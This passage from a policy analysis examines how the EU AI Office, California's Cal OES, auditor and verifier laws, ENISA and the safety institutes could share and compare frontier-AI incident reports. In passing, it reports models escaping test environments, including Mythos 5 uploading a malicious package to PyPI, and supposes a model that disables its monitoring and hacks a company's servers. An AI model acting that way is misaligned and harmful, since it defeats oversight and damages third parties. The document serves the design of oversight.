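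The scientific panel must include at least one expert from each EU member state and each associated country in the European Free Trade Association or European Economic Area, and no more than three from any one country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The one-per-country minimum fills about half the seats. At least 80% of members must come from these countries, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. The panel can therefore include a few American or British specialists who couldn't take a contract post at the Office.

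The University of Cambridge has named five members who work or used to work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, studies how to measure what AI systems can do, the problem that makes companies' results hard to compare.

Panel members have other jobs, so their time will be limited. If each of the 60 members gave the Office five eight-hour days a year, the total would be 2,400 hours, or 1.5 full-time equivalents. That isn't enough time to read and code every model report, but members could review the Office's method of comparing companies, or spend a day on the one claim in ten that its own staff can't judge.

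The AI Act doesn't give the panel a standing right to read companies' filings. Members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission may appoint them to help evaluate a model. In both cases they must keep what they learn confidential. It isn't public whether members saw any filings before their October meeting on models escaping human control. If they didn't, they discussed the incidents with roughly the same information as a well-informed outsider.

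Each member publishes a declaration of interests, and the Office must have procedures for preventing conflicts, as the Future of Life Institute also describes. The declarations let readers check whether a member has ties to a developer. The Office could easily exclude a member with such ties from work on that company. This wouldn't fully solve the problem in an industry-wide comparison, because the member could still favour the company by judging its rivals harshly.

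### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It directs the Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how organizations apply, what qualifies them and when they can lose their status, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's verifier system "first-in-the-nation". SB 813 explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier before developing or releasing a model. Developers have some incentive to hire one, because a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody later sues over harm from the model.

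SB 813 also gives Cal OES very little information. Each verifier must report annually to the Government Operations Agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but needn't include what it found at any company. Cal OES could read these reports to learn which verifiers test models in similar ways, but it would have no right to see the test results.

An earlier version of SB 813 might have helped more than the final law, which leaves the work with an existing agency. In June 2026 the bill would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). GovBuddy's summary of a superseded version describes a commission that would have supplied AI expertise and kept in regular contact with other state agencies. Cal OES, with its two positions, could have benefited from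 such an office.

AB 1405, the other new law, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can use the registry to report an auditor's misconduct. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the Legislature's summary of the law includes no requirement to send Cal OES a copy.

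In both systems the company usually pays its own auditor. SB 813 allows this at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor still has reason to hope for repeat business. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from taking work where a relationship would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. An earlier version would have required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, whichever came first. Under the final rule, an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit was over.

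The registry could also cost far more than Cal OES's AI work. The Government Operations Agency expected the 2025 version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is eight to 16 times the $618,000 that Cal OES gets for SB 53. However, registration fees would cover some of the registry's cost, and it will also include auditors of ordinary AI systems.

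According to the Governor of California's announcement, the September executive order required agencies to speed up work on both laws, and the November recommendations would make independent oversight compulsory. Until lawmakers act on those recommendations, Cal OES may benefit most from the working groups that SB 813 requires, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Cal OES could ask one of the groups to draft an optional template for internal-use summaries, at almost no cost. Developers would be more likely to use a template that their own engineers had helped write.

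Cal OES could also set up its own small panel. Ten experts working four eight-hour days a year would cost $96,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. By the earlier estimate, Cal OES has $150,000 to $175,000 a year left after paying its two SB 53 staff, so it could probably afford the panel if its computer systems stay cheap. The Government Operations Agency found four outside advisers for its November report within two months, so some experts are willing to help the state.

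### ENISA and the Joint Research Centre

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing frontier models. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos by June 2026. In September, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing a newer version of Mythos and one of OpenAI's strongest models. The arrangement was voluntary, took five months to reach and followed pressure from members of the European Parliament. The Commission hasn't said whether that pressure led to the arrangement.

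ENISA has access to models from two rival companies, so it could give them the same hacking tasks and compare them directly. It isn't public whether it has done so. Agence Europe reported that ENISA supports DG CONNECT and the department's cybersecurity unit. The AI Safety unit is separate, so it may not see the results unless someone passes them on. A company that gave access voluntarily might object if the results later appeared in a case against it.

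In the same week as The Next Web's report, Anthropic revealed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An agency that tests the model needs a secure environment and staff who can tell whether the model has escaped it.

Checking the output can also take more work than running the test. Mythos produced 23,019 possible software vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. If an expert needed an hour to check each one, the job would take more than 14 person-years. ENISA would have to check a random sample, which would let it estimate how often the model is right but could miss the model's most dangerous discovery.

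The EU may soon have more capacity to test models. eWeek reported that an EU action plan from July 2026 would add testing infrastructure. According to the plan, as published by the Council of the European Union, open models are expected to keep getting closer to the strongest closed ones. Anyone can test an open model without asking its developer. European officials could therefore practise on open models and find faults in their tests before testing closed models, which they might be able to access for only a few weeks.

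The Joint Research Centre is the easiest partner for the AI Office to share documents with because both belong to the Commission. Its researchers also don't depend on AI companies for income. It already helps supervise online platforms, whose risk ratings are also hard to compare, so it could help design a common scale for AI developers. But it has to hire under the same rules as the AI Office and is unlikely to have many people who have worked on frontier models.

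### The British and American safety institutes

The AI Office belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI. It was one of three members that tested AI agents' hacking abilities in the network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Officials can use joint exercises like this to see how much results change when different teams run the same test. If two institutes get very different scores for one model, officials should be cautious about comparing two companies that used different testers.

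The UK AI Security Institute would be the AI Office's most valuable foreign partner. It has far more technical staff than the Office, but the Office can legally demand documents and access. The two could freely share test designs that reveal nothing confidential about a company, and each could run the tests on models it has access to. The Office would save months of development and could rely on tests that another government had already tried.

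The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. It hired SecureBio before the AI Office did. If both governments use similar tests, they could compare results more easily without exchanging companies' filings. SecureBio would still need each government's permission to reuse what it built for the other.

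Cal OES isn't part of the network, whose members represent countries and the EU, and doesn't appear to have announced an agreement with any safety institute. It could still ask for advice, and CAISI is the obvious choice for a report about biological weapons, since SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government. But CAISI wouldn't have to reply, and relations between California and the Trump administration on AI are poor.

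### Other state agencies

California's Attorney General can share whistleblower reports with Cal OES, which the safety institutes can't do. Employees of AI companies can send these reports to the Attorney General under SB 53, and the law's text, as given by Counsel Stack, allows either office to pass them to "appropriate state agencies". The Attorney General could therefore tell Cal OES about an incident that an employee had described but the company had never reported. If employees at two companies described the same weakness, Cal OES could compare their accounts with both companies' summaries.

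Evidence from the Attorney General's subpoenas would be even more informative, but investigators usually have to keep it confidential while a case continues. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could also make cooperation awkward. If Cal OES staff regularly helped the lawyers, other developers might write less in their summaries.

The Department of Technology is mainly useful for background. Cal OES could send the department's SB 53 manager an incident report and ask whether the failure it describes is common.

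New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, creates a similar body within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Many companies will have to report to both New York and California.

The New York office could be a better partner for Cal OES than the AI Office in some ways, because lawmakers based much of the final RAISE Act on SB 53. The two states could agree on the same categories and fields before either has many reports, when changes are easiest. They could then add up their published totals, if they had a way to avoid counting the same incident twice. Exchanging the reports themselves is harder, because SB 53 doesn't define "appropriate state agencies" and the phrase most naturally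 means California agencies.

### Who may see companies' reports

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including contractors, to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and investigations. The AI Office can still share information with national authorities in the EU when they need it to apply the Act. It can also combine several companies' filings internally without breaching confidentiality, because the information stays within the Office.

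Article 78 may cause more trouble for studies that last several years. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must delete it when they no longer need it for that task. If the Office demands a company's test logs for one investigation and closes the case in 2028, it might have to delete logs that an analyst would want to compare with results from 2030. The Office could reduce this problem by stating from the start that it also needs the data to monitor systemic risk over time, and by keeping short coded records instead of whole documents.

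SB 53 treats incident reports and internal-use summaries differently:

| Material | Public-records requests | Other US government bodies | Foreign bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident reports | Exempt | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Not mentioned |
| California internal-use summaries | Exempt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Office filings | Article 78 protects confidential parts | Only regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | Same rule for any country outside the EU |

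Cal OES must limit access to material about internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know". The law doesn't define "personnel". The term might cover a contractor working in Cal OES's offices under its supervision, but probably not an outside academic on an advisory panel. Lawmakers listed who may receive incident reports but made no such list for the summaries, so the safest reading is that the summaries stay within Cal OES. An outside expert could still answer a general question, such as whether a certain kind of monitoring is easy to defeat, without seeing any company's summary.

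The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use". A cautious lawyer could argue that this includes a report of an incident that happened during internal use. Cal OES would then have to reconcile the rule with its permission to pass incident reports on. It could settle the question in published guidance before it has to decide within a day in a serious case.

The exemption from California's Public Records Act doesn't by itself forbid officials from sharing an incident report with another authority. They have to weigh the risks first, but could remove sensitive technical details and send the rest.

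### Comparing two reports of one incident

Suppose a developer is using a model internally in California when the model switches off its monitoring and breaks into a German company's servers. The developer decides the incident is reportable under both laws. It sends the AI Office an initial report within five days, followed by regular updates and a final report. It sends Cal OES one paragraph within 15 days. In that paragraph, the developer writes that the model acted "briefly", but in the European report it gives the duration as three days.

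By comparing the two reports, Cal OES would learn the cause and see that the developer had understated how long the attack lasted. The AI Office would learn less from California's short report, but it could check whether the developer had given both governments the same account. Officials could also make sure that a worldwide count included the incident only once.

Cal OES probably can't send its report directly to the EU, because SB 53 doesn't list the EU among the recipients. The law doesn't expressly ban sending reports to anyone else, but courts often read a list like this as complete. Cal OES could send the report to the federal government, which might then share it with the EU under federal rules. That route would be slow and would depend on an administration that has little enthusiasm for SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

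Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission doesn't appear to have a public arrangement of this kind with Cal OES. Even if the two signed one, lawyers might ask whether a state's emergency-management agency counts as a country's regulatory authority. The same question would arise for the UK institute and CAISI, which test models but don't regulate companies. The Commission may therefore find it hardest to share filings with the partners that have the most expertise.

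The developer can remove most of these obstacles by agreeing to let the two bodies share its information, since many of the rules exist to protect its secrets. It could also send each body a copy of what it sent the other. The AI Office and Cal OES could invite every developer to do this, perhaps with a checkbox on the reporting form. Agreeing would spare a company some duplicate questions, but one that had given the two bodies different accounts would probably refuse, so the incidents officials can compare may not be typical.

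A smaller step would be to ask developers to put the same reference number on both reports. If developers allowed it, the two bodies could then identify duplicates by exchanging only those numbers. The two bodies don't need permission to discuss news stories, company blog posts and published frameworks, or to agree on definitions. For most cross-company statistics, common definitions would help more than access to each other's files.

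The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services could lawfully compare their methods and public information today, but they would probably need the developer's consent to compare its confidential reports. A formal arrangement could make comparing those reports routine on the European side. California would be safer amending SB 53 to name foreign regulators as possible recipients, because officials can't add recipients to the law's list by agreement.

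### How federal reporting could leave Cal OES with less data

Cal OES could receive fewer incident reports if it uses SB 53's option to accept a federal reporting system. Developers that chose to follow the federal rules could then report only to the federal government.

Suppose ten developers have two reportable incidents each in a year, and six of them switch to the federal system. Cal OES's total would fall from 20 reports to eight, though the models were no safer. The fall would be statistically significant on the test used earlier (p-value about 0.04), so a reader could mistake it for an improvement in safety. The other 12 incidents wouldn't appear in the annual report unless Cal OES learned of them some other way.

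Finding weaknesses that companies share would also become harder. If the same flaw affected one developer in each group, Cal OES would see one incident and have no reason to suspect a pattern. It would still get every developer's internal-use summaries, which might mention the flaw, but these cover risks and needn't describe every incident.

A federal system could be better for the country. One agency would receive reports from developers in every state, and it might have intelligence about foreign hackers that California lacks. Developers would also have fewer forms to fill in. These are good reasons for California to accept one, as long as Cal OES gets copies of the reports.

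Cal OES could insist on that, because the law says it "may" designate a federal rule but doesn't require it to. It could wait until the federal agency had agreed in writing to send copies. It must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, for example because a new administration has weakened it. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates SB 53, but without copies of the reports, California might never learn of the violation.
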